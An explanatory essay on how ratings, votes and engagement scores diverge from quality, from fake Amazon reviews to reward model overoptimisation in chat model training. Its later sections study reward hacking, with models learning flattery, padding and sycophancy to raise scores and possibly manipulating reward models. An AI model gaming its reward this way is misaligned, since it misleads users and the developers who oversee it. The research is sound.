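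Average ratings began to fall within a week or two of the last post recruiting reviewers, and they ended lower than before the campaign. One-star reviews became more common, especially for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when recruiting began. Two months after sellers stopped buying reviews, more than 20% of new ratings for these products were one star. Some angry customers may have chosen one star to pull down an inflated average, so the ratings probably exaggerate how bad the products were. But those customers had still expected something better than they received.

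Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products. The deletions seemed well targeted, but they came on average more than 100 days after the reviews were posted, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. The products also kept their better position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting ended, so a seller could profit before Amazon removed the reviews. Faster detection looks possible, because the same people review many of the products whose sellers buy fake reviews. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, a researcher who tracked the Facebook groups explains that this network of shared reviewers can be used to identify such products with high accuracy.

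### The law on fake reviews

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews has been in force since October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, companies may not use fake reviews, hide a reviewer's ties to the company, suppress negative reviews or offer rewards for reviews that express a particular opinion. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

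Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced ten warning letters to companies, according to DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025). In April 2026 it charged TruHeight, which sells supplements supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged that employees posing as customers had written several thousand five-star reviews on TruHeight's website. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but the company and its two principals have to pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they can't afford the rest.

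In May 2026 the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses while employing no repair technicians. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the owner, employees and relatives are accused of posting five-star ratings for these businesses and buying more. In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million over FTC claims that included suppressing negative reviews, breaking shipping promises and making misleading statements about supply chains, according to Newsroom America. It is unclear how much of the sum relates to reviews.

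A handful of cases is a small deterrent when there are thousands of requests a day. Many of the sellers are also hard for an American agency to reach. Sherry He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70% of the products they tracked, and 84% of those records led to sellers in China.

On the day of the warning letters, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI company that had settled a case about fake reviews. AI-written reviews probably matter most on sites where anyone can post. In the Amazon market, the product was by far the largest expense, so free AI-written text saves the seller very little.

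### Higher ratings without fraud

Scores can also lose their value even when every rating comes from a real customer and nobody pays for it. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. To test whether sellers had improved or buyers had become more generous, the researchers examined more than five million transactions over more than ten years on an online labour platform. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attribute some of the rise to greater satisfaction, but at least 35–45% of it to lower standards.

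Their explanation starts with the burden of giving a bad rating. A passenger who gives a driver three stars may feel guilty about the driver's income or fear retaliation, as Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* describes. Uber added to the burden by asking riders to explain any rating below five stars.

Ratings also rise because readers compare each one with the usual rating. If most drivers average 4.0, a passenger can give a four after an ordinary trip without hurting the driver. But if some passengers round up out of kindness and the average rises to 4.5, a four pulls a driver below average. Passengers who would have given a four then give a five, which raises the average again. The process stops only when nearly everyone gets the top mark. In early 2017, nearly 90% of UberX trips in Chicago received five stars.

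A change on the labour platform supports this account. When the platform introduced a new kind of feedback that only it could see, employers were candid. Once it made the new scores public, those scores began to inflate too. Better work alone does not easily explain the rise, because it began when a low score could first hurt someone.

Rating inflation makes it harder to tell sellers apart. Suppose a good driver gets five stars on 95% of trips and a mediocre one on 90%. Each would need about 220 rated trips before the gap was twice the typical error from luck. If passengers used more of the scale, and the two shares were 60% and 40%, about 48 trips each would be enough.

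Keeping ratings private makes them more honest, but then customers can't use them. Another approach is to change the question. Garg and Johari (2018) analysed a randomised trial in which an online labour market added a question to its feedback form and varied the wording and the possible answers. Demanding descriptions of the top grades reduced the inflation. An employer who is happy to click five stars for adequate work may hesitate to call the freelancer the best they have ever hired. Such wording may not keep its meaning for ten years, though, because the guilt and the fear of retaliation are still there.

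### Feeds that rank by predicted reactions

Social media companies attach a score to every post before anyone votes on it. Software predicts how likely a particular user is to react in various ways and combines the predictions, roughly as

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that the company gives to it. The posts with the highest scores go to the top. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

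The reactions a platform rewards affect what people make for it. YouTube at first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time, reasoning that people soon leave a video that doesn't match its title or thumbnail. Creators then had a reason to make videos longer, and viewers could still regret the time they spent watching. YouTube later began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued" watch time. Since only a small fraction of viewers answer, the company trained a model to predict everyone else's ratings. This model is very similar to a chatbot's reward model. Each change fixed a known weakness of the previous target, but outsiders can't easily check how much better off viewers are, because YouTube holds the survey answers.

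In 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that start conversations. According to documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. A holiday photo with 100 likes would get 100 points, while a post about immigration with 10 likes, 20 angry emoji reactions and 5 substantial comments would get 260.

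According to an internal Facebook report, a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Facebook's own data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. The company reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages, to zero in 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their overall activity did not fall.

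### What users say they want

A company that ranks by engagement relies on revealed preference, which is what people's behaviour suggests they want. This can differ from their stated preference, which is what they say they want when asked. For example, people may read an infuriating argument to the end but say they don't want to see such arguments.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose with the most recent ones. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order, by saying which emotions the author expressed, how the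 tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

| What users rated | Ranked by engagement, compared with latest first |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | 0.47 standard deviations higher |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | 0.75 higher |
| Hostility toward the other political side | 0.24 higher |
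| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | 0.18 lower |

If the ratings followed bell curves, a tweet that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm ranked highly would be angrier than one of the newest tweets about 63% of the time, but users would want to see it more only about 52% of the time. For political tweets, they would want to see the highly ranked one more only about 45% of the time, which means they slightly preferred the newest tweets. Users also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement-ranked tweets.

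The survey covered happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, and users reported more of all four with the ranked tweets. The researchers had expected users to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for how well they bring people back. A ranking can apparently keep people on a site by increasing unpleasant emotions as well as pleasant ones.

The companies have a reasonable defence. Randomised experiments inside Twitter found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the latest tweets first, and users could switch to the chronological version at any time. Facebook justified its 2018 change by citing research that linked talking with friends to well-being, and said it expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Some accusations against recommendation systems have also turned out to be too simple. Milli and colleagues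 cite studies in which viewers often reached extremist YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had often blamed YouTube for leading them there. They also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation over up to three months.

Engagement carries some information about value, since users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall. The difference is small for a system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour for each user, though the comparison was demanding because the latest tweets came from accounts users had chosen themselves. The experiments on polarisation also can't detect a change in what people post. If writers across the site have learned that angry posts spread further, a user who switches to the chronological feed will still find angry posts there.

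Ranking content by what people say they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but almost entirely because the re-sorting removed tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the user's own side. Each user had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so the researchers can't predict from this what a whole platform would look like. The study does suggest that people can still favour agreeable content over informative content when they consider whether they want more of it.

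### How a chat model differs from a seller

Amazon's sellers, Uber's passengers and the Polish party all changed their behaviour because a score had consequences. Even if star ratings had matched product tests well, that would be little reason to trust the rating of a product whose seller had since started buying reviews.

If a compliment in the first line raises a chat model's score, training makes compliments more common, even though nobody decided to deceive anyone and whether or not the model knows it is being scored. A fine that might deter a supplement company has no effect in a training run because the model has no income to protect, so the developer has to change the score or the training instead.

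Each fake review costs the lamp seller about $19.40, so the seller stops buying them when the extra sales no longer cover the cost. A trained chat model can add a compliment to every answer at almost no cost. The KL penalty is the closest thing to a similar limit, but it applies to better answers as well as to more flattering ones.

Some of the differences favour chat models. Passengers spare drivers because a driver can lose their job over a low rating. Few people have that reason to spare a chatbot, so kindness should inflate its ratings less. Developers also have more control than Amazon, which can't redesign a seller's bad lamp. They can compare a model's answers with an independent measure before release and retrain the model if the score and the measure disagree. But a developer has to want to make that comparison, and a company whose sales depend on its place in a public ranking has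 much the same incentives as the lamp seller.

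## How far can a score be optimised before quality falls?

Training a chat model to earn more votes usually raises its vote score, but whether its answers improve depends on why votes and quality differ. If the difference is mostly random, further training brings smaller and smaller improvements but does no harm. If voters reward something that makes answers worse, even a little training can lower quality.

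### Four ways for votes and quality to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures by mechanism.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example with votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | High scores come partly from error, so choosing by score also selects for error | The top answer on a forum page is usually good, but it usually had a lucky start too |
| Extremal | The link between score and quality holds in the ordinary range and breaks far outside it | Voters prefer three paragraphs to one line, so a model learns to write three pages |
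| Causal | Someone raises the score by a route that bypasses quality | Careful writers use headings, so a developer adds headings to careless answers |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the score | A lamp seller buys five-star reviews |

Regressional error affects every imperfect score, but it is the mildest of the four types because the highest-scoring answer still has the highest expected quality. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional error hardly resembles Goodhart's original law, and that "adversarial" may be too broad a category to be useful. Both objections have some force, but the types need different repairs. Adding more voters will average out an answer's lucky start, but it won't correct for a liking for headings that the voters share.

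### Picking the best of n answers

Take regressional error alone. Suppose votes and quality both follow bell curves with a correlation of r, and measure each in its own standard deviations. An answer that is 1 standard deviation above average in votes is then, on average, r standard deviations above average in quality. For best-of-n this gives

expected gain in quality = r × E(n)

where E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

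| n | Gain in score, E(n) | Gain in quality if r = 0.6 | Gain in quality if r = 0.2 | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.35 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.47 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.65 | 5.91 |

Quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Even with a correlation of 0.2, roughly what the comparison of Amazon ratings with product tests implied, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is about a third of a standard deviation better than a random pick. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 takes over 60 times as much computing but doesn't quite double the gain.

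To compute the KL divergence in the last column, take the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(P/Q), where P is the new probability of an answer and Q the old one. If a model used to give a certain answer 1% of the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6. For best-of-n the formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

E(n) grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, so under these assumptions the gain in quality is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Researchers therefore often plot their results against that square root. A straight line means the score is still as good a guide to quality as it was at the start.

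### Training on the same votes

Now suppose that an answer has two features, substance s and pleasing style p. They vary independently, s with a variance of 9 and p with a variance of 1. Voters like both, and style moves them more, point for point:

votes = s + 2p

helpfulness = s − p

Style lowers helpfulness here because compliments and padding waste the reader's time and hide mistakes. The covariance of votes and helpfulness is 9 − 2 = 7, and their variances are 13 and 10, so the correlation is 7/√130, or 0.61. Anyone who checked these votes against expert reviews would probably be satisfied with them. Picking the answer with the most votes out of 16 raises helpfulness by about 3.4 points.

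A trainer can go beyond the answers that already exist. Suppose s and p are equally easy to change, so that only the total distance moved matters. The trainer then gains the most votes for a given distance by moving in the direction (1, 2), adding two points of style for every point of substance. Each such step adds 5 votes and takes away 1 point of helpfulness.

| Method | Substance | Style | Votes | Helpfulness |
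| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick the most-voted of 16 | +4.4 | +1.0 | +6.4 | +3.4 |
| Train, with s and p equally cheap to change | +1.3 | +2.5 | +6.4 | −1.3 |

The votes rise by the same amount in both rows. Selection works because existing answers differ a lot in substance and little in style, so an answer with many votes usually got them for its substance. Training, however, can produce amounts of style that hardly any existing answer has. The resulting failure is causal rather than a matter of luck, and it would occur even if the reward model predicted these votes perfectly.

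A correlation between votes and quality in existing data is a good reason to choose among existing answers by their votes, but it isn't enough to justify training on the votes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this difference. The researchers call a score a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal under the system's existing behaviour, and they count it as hacked if optimising it makes performance on the true goal worse than before. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the score is average speed. Higher speeds went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but when the researchers trained the cars to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and commutes ended up longer than at the start. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control,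 and in a language model trained on a learned reward.

Economists have studied a version of this problem in employment contracts. In Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model, one party sets tasks for another but can measure only some of the results. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this model to AI training and proves that, under five assumptions, any optimised system puts too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. An answer can still improve overall while those qualities lag behind, so the proof does not show that optimisation makes answers worse.

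### What a KL penalty changes

The damage in the example depends on style being as cheap to change as substance. A KL penalty alters the prices. If training shifts the averages of s and p but leaves their spread alone, then

KL = (change in s)²/18 + (change in p)²/2

A one-point shift in style now uses nine times as much KL as a one-point shift in substance, because style varied so little in the original answers. The direction that gains votes with the least KL becomes (9, 2), or nine points of substance for every two of style. For the same 6.4 extra votes, substance rises by 4.4, style by 1.0 and helpfulness by 3.4, as with best-of-16. The move chosen by the trainer that penalises style and substance equally would have used about twice as much KL.

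Under the penalty, helpfulness rises only if votes and helpfulness are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. A positive correlation among forum posts written by people doesn't guarantee a positive correlation there. If the starting model already flatters some users heavily and others not at all, style varies widely in its answers, and the penalty for further flattery is small. With a variance of 5 for p instead of 1, the covariance becomes 9 − 10 = −1, and training lowers helpfulness however strong the penalty is.

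Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that the score minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the true improvement, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. Their proof uses a different penalty from the usual one, and the difference matters when errors can be very large.

### The overoptimisation curves

Real reward models don't follow a two-term formula, so their failures have to be measured. Tracing a whole curve takes so many judgments that collecting them from people is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The researchers used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and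 3 billion parameters, to predict those preferences. They optimised a GPT-3 model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

The predicted score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

α is roughly the rate at which true quality improves at first, and β sets how soon it starts to decline. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The gain is 1.2 at both about 150 and about 22,000 answers, so a developer who went from the first to the second would use nearly 150 times as much computing for no improvement in quality.

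Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. When they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, the formula still predicted the gold score well.

Larger reward models reached higher peaks and declined more slowly, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size that the peak could be predicted in advance. More data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A chat model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

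For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did, though it reached a higher gold score at its peak. A KL divergence of 10 can therefore be excessive for one method and cautious for another. Adding a KL penalty did not produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. This may be because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already produces, so even without a penalty it starts with changes that are easy for the model to make. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on the training settings.

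The researchers attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional error and most of the decline to extremal error, which arises, for example, when answers are longer than any in the reward model's training data. The curves don't include adversarial failure, in which a model deliberately manipulates the reward model, because the researchers did not think their models were capable of it. They expected that the curves might not hold for models that are. Chat models have become far more capable since 2022, so that warning now matters more than the exact formulas.

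### Rare answers with enormous scores

If errors in the score follow a bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that a model has to change a great deal to exploit them. For example, raising the average error by 10 standard deviations takes a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection disappears if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

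Say that a reward model occasionally overrates an answer, and that the chance of overrating one by more than t points is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. The standard deviation of this error is just under one point. A chat model can raise its average score by at least 10 points by producing a few absurdly overrated answers:

| | Overrated by 1,000 points or more | Overrated by 1,000,000 points or more |
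| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency before training | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ |
| Frequency after training | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rise in average score | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 100,000 | about 100,000,000 |

When the error in a score is heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score by giving an extremely overrated answer once in 100,000 responses. The other 99,999 answers are unchanged, so users gain nothing. For the same rise in average score, the KL divergence is smaller when the overrated answers are more extreme, so the penalty is weakest against the most overrated answers. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. By contrast, they prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper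 limit.

The researchers examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. On ordinary text from a chat model, scores from the reward model they studied most closely looked approximately normal. An automated search for high-scoring text found only strings so improbable that using one in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, both small by today's standards. However, the researchers could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

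Their reassuring result also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they say is probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They find that when quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, selecting on the score keeps raising quality even if error is related to quality. The substance-and-style example narrowly meets this condition, with variances of 10 for helpfulness and 9 for the error. Under their formula, helpfulness accounts for 7/13 of any gain in votes from selection, which matches the 3.4 points out of 6.4 in the table. They call this case "benign", although votes no longer show which answer is better among the very top scorers.

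Heavy tails can do more harm than Kwa and colleagues' theorem suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguished scores that become useless when optimised too far from scores that become harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi later constructed a harmful case, in which the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest. With votes, this would mean that the most flattering answers are also the least informative. Selecting ever higher scores then drives quality to its minimum. This single constructed example proves that such a decline can happen, but doesn't show how often it does.

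In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails by raising each predicted score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. With the 8th power, scores of 2 and 3 become 256 and 6,561. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. When they trained with a KL penalty, that score rose and then collapsed. With a Rényi penalty, which punishes large jumps in the probability of particular answers more severely, it rose and levelled off.

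The transformation doesn't change the ranking of answers, so best-of-n would pick the same answers with or without it. But reinforcement learning averages the scores, so one enormous value can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore reduce the danger by capping the score. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows what a KL penalty would fail to stop if reward models in use had such tails, though they don't claim that these models do.

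The chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend works on the same principle as the Rényi penalty. It depends on the square of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so in the table above it grows as the overrated answers become more extreme. In their experiments it often gave better true results than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the penalty's strength. But if votes and helpfulness are negatively correlated in the starting model's answers, as in the substance-and-style problem, a better measure of distance from that model won't help.

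### More votes, and fresh ones

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but couldn't fit a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The reasoning resembles that for best-of-n sampling. Comparisons can only help a developer find the best of the M answers they cover, and the expected maximum of M draws grows with the square root of ln M. Once the model's distance K from the starting model exceeds about ln M, the data cannot support any further gain.

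The researchers tested the part of the formula that involves M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. By the formula alone, that 500-fold increase in data raises the peak by only about 40%. The results fitted the formula closely and clearly ruled out gains in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

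The same pattern appeared when they repeated the test with random noise that reversed about a third of the preferences. Votes can evidently contain a lot of random error and still be useful for training. But a shared taste for flattery pushes votes in the same direction every time, so collecting more votes only measures that taste more precisely.

New votes help in a way that more old ones can't, because training moves a chat model's answers away from those used to train the reward model. Developers therefore often collect comparisons on the new answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that splitting one long run into k such rounds adds βd ln k to the final gain, if α and β stay the same. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds with a small chat model and a simulated judge. The true score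 collapsed at high KL divergence and ended below zero after one round, but stayed positive after four. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best.

Most of the benefit had arrived by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried. Runs that restarted from the original model each round were the most reliable, while runs that continued from an overoptimised model often failed to recover. A developer who notices the problem late may therefore have to go back to an older version, because collecting better votes on the overoptimised one may not be enough.

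### How much the simulations tell us about real votes

In all of these curves, a large reward model's score stands in for true quality. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies this by comparing a small model that imitates a large one to a developer's reward model that imitates people, who are more complicated still. This setup captures the gap between votes and predicted votes but leaves out the gap between helpfulness and votes, an omission that Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

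The substance-and-style example shows how much the omission can matter. If a reward model predicted the votes, s + 2p, without error, an experiment of this design would show no gap between predicted and true scores at any KL divergence, because it would also use s + 2p as the truth. Optimisation would appear to succeed completely, even though helpfulness fell from the first step. If voters have a bias that training can exploit, helpfulness will probably peak before the votes do, and the simulated peak will then overstate how far the score can be optimised before quality falls.

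Simulations also differ from practice in ways that can understate or overstate the risk of overoptimisation. The gold model and its imitators often belong to the same family and may share blind spots that people don't have, which would make the imitation look safer than it is. However, many of the simulated reward models were tiny, and small ones are overoptimised sooner. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls the difference between synthetic and real settings an important concern, and tries to narrow it by having GPT-4o compare successive versions of a model. But GPT-4o was also trained on human approval, so its judgements may reflect the same tastes as the voters'.

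The general pattern, in which quality rises and then falls, seems to hold in other settings. Laidlaw and colleagues cite 2020 work by Stiennon and others in which models trained on human feedback eventually produced nonsense when the learned reward was optimised too far. Lambert describes the same rise and fall when people or separate tests judge the answers, and adds that too much training can leave a model wordy, sycophantic or rigid even when no reward hacking is measurable. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that deployed products can be affected too. But the location of the peak depended on the size of the reward model, the amount of data and the training method, so a published curve is not a reliable guide to a safe KL divergence for a new chat model.

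### Choosing where to stop

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough system does worse than an uninformed one if it fully maximises a score containing too little information about the true goal. It also proves that, however little information the score can hold, some such score still helps if the system's capabilities are limited enough. These results support optimising imperfect scores only moderately, but they don't give developers a numerical target.

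The score can't show when quality starts to fall, because it keeps rising afterwards. A developer needs a separate measure of quality, but it can be fairly small. Suppose they save ten versions of the model during training and ask experts to compare 200 answers from each with answers from the original. That takes 2,000 judgments, while Aouad and colleagues' largest run used 300,000 comparisons. Each version's win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a collapse in quality but not a slight decline.

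Picking the version with the highest win rate is also best-of-n, with n = 10. If all ten versions were equally good, luck alone would make the winner look about 5 points better than it was. The developer should have experts judge the chosen version again on new questions before believing the result.

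## What happens when forum upvotes are used to train or grade a model?

Forums have collected votes for years, so developers can use them before anyone has rated their model's answers. The votes are free and cover a very wide range of questions. But forum users vote on other people's posts, for their own reasons, and developers have to convert those votes into something a model can learn from.

OpenAI used upvotes as a simple filter when it collected about 40 gigabytes of text to train GPT-2, an early language model, and wanted that text to be better than the average web page. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the company collected links that Reddit users had posted up to December 2017 and kept those with a score of at least 3. Reddit posts start at 1, so two net upvotes were enough. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports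 that the model matched or beat three of four earlier systems on a test of questions about a passage, without using the test's 127,000 training examples. That result doesn't show how much the votes helped. Still, a threshold this low is a cautious way to use votes, because it removes links that hardly anyone approved of and gives no extra credit to very popular ones.

### Turning scores into pairs

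A reward model learns from pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made 5.8 million such pairs from Stack Exchange. They gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative total got −1. An accepted answer with 14 upvotes scored 5, because the base-2 logarithm of 15 is 3.9, which rounds to 4, and acceptance added 1. An answer with 30 upvotes that the asker did not accept also scored 5, because the base-2 logarithm of 31 is 4.95. The researchers paired only answers with different scores, so they would not have paired these two.

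Because of the logarithm, each extra point takes about twice as many votes, so a very popular answer gains little from its last few hundred. Rounding removes small differences in score, so answers with 11 and 21 upvotes get the same score. Acceptance adds about as much to the score as doubling the votes. This bonus seems high for some topics, since accepted answers about Java security were insecure just as often as the rest.

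The formula doesn't correct for the head start that early answers get. Researchers at Stanford did so in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit communities. They count a comment as the better of two only if it was posted later and has the higher score. If a comment from 9 a.m. has a score of 40 and one from noon has 60, they include the pair because the noon comment collected more approval in less time. If the scores were reversed, they would leave the pair out because the three extra hours might explain the gap.

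This removes the advantage of having been on the page longer. Herding remains because readers still see the score before they vote, and once the later comment moves ahead, Reddit shows it to more people. The dataset's documentation also warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, since most comments cite no evidence. The first comment under a post can never be the preferred one in a pair, so a reward model trained on this data gets no examples where a quick, correct first reply is preferred.

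A label also hides how close the contest was. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give an example from the Stanford data in which someone asks why recipes contain so much sugar. A comment about how sugar balances the richness of a cheesecake has 101 votes, and three others have 15, 14 and 9. With ordinary labels, a model learns that 15 beats 14 in exactly the way that 101 beats 9. Cho and colleagues replace the label with an estimated probability that the first comment is better:

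(v₁ + 1) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts. This gives 0.91 for 101 against 9, and 0.52 for 15 against 14. It's a sensible repair, though the formula treats every vote as a choice between the two comments. Reddit readers can upvote both, or never scroll far enough to see the second.

### Fifteen million pairs

The best evidence for forum votes comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources, then tested how often it picked the right answer from new pairs, where guessing would get about 50%.

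| Source of the votes | Arena visitors' choices | Answers with a known solution | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 60.2 | 64.3 | 89.8 |

Stack Exchange beat Reddit and Quora on all five tests, including RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Reddit's lead over Quora on RewardBench is less conclusive, because Quora did better on three of the other four tests, though on one of them by only 0.2 points.

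The mathematics row is surprising because a model trained only on votes on mathematical answers predicted the choices of arena visitors as well as a model trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that general preferences carry over from one subject to another. A simpler explanation is that voters generally like long answers, and the model had learned to favor them.

The main experiment helps to separate the two. The team collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, testing each one as training went on. The results depended on what the test asked for:

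- **Spotting flawed answers.** These tests contained well-written answers that had factual errors, missed part of the question or wandered off topic. Models of every size kept improving with more data.
- **Recognising correct answers.** On six tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions, the smallest model failed to improve on any. The middle one improved on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. The largest improved on all six.
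- **Agreeing with someone's taste.** The judges here were arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4. More votes brought little or no improvement, and sometimes the models got worse.

A model that had learned only to count words would not keep getting better at rejecting polished answers that contain mistakes. Individual voters are often wrong, but their separate mistakes partly cancel out over millions of pairs, and what remains seems to include a preference for correct answers. This is consistent with the high scores of insecure code on Stack Overflow, because the coding tests check only whether a program works, not whether it is secure.

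Early in training, the model judged answers mostly by their length. It was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the longer answer had more votes, but on only 57% of pairs in which the shorter one did. With more data, the second figure rose and the first held steady. When successive versions of the model were used to pick the best of 256 answers from a chat model, the chosen answers got shorter. A developer with only a small sample of forum votes may therefore end up with a reward model that has learned little beyond voters' preference for longer answers.

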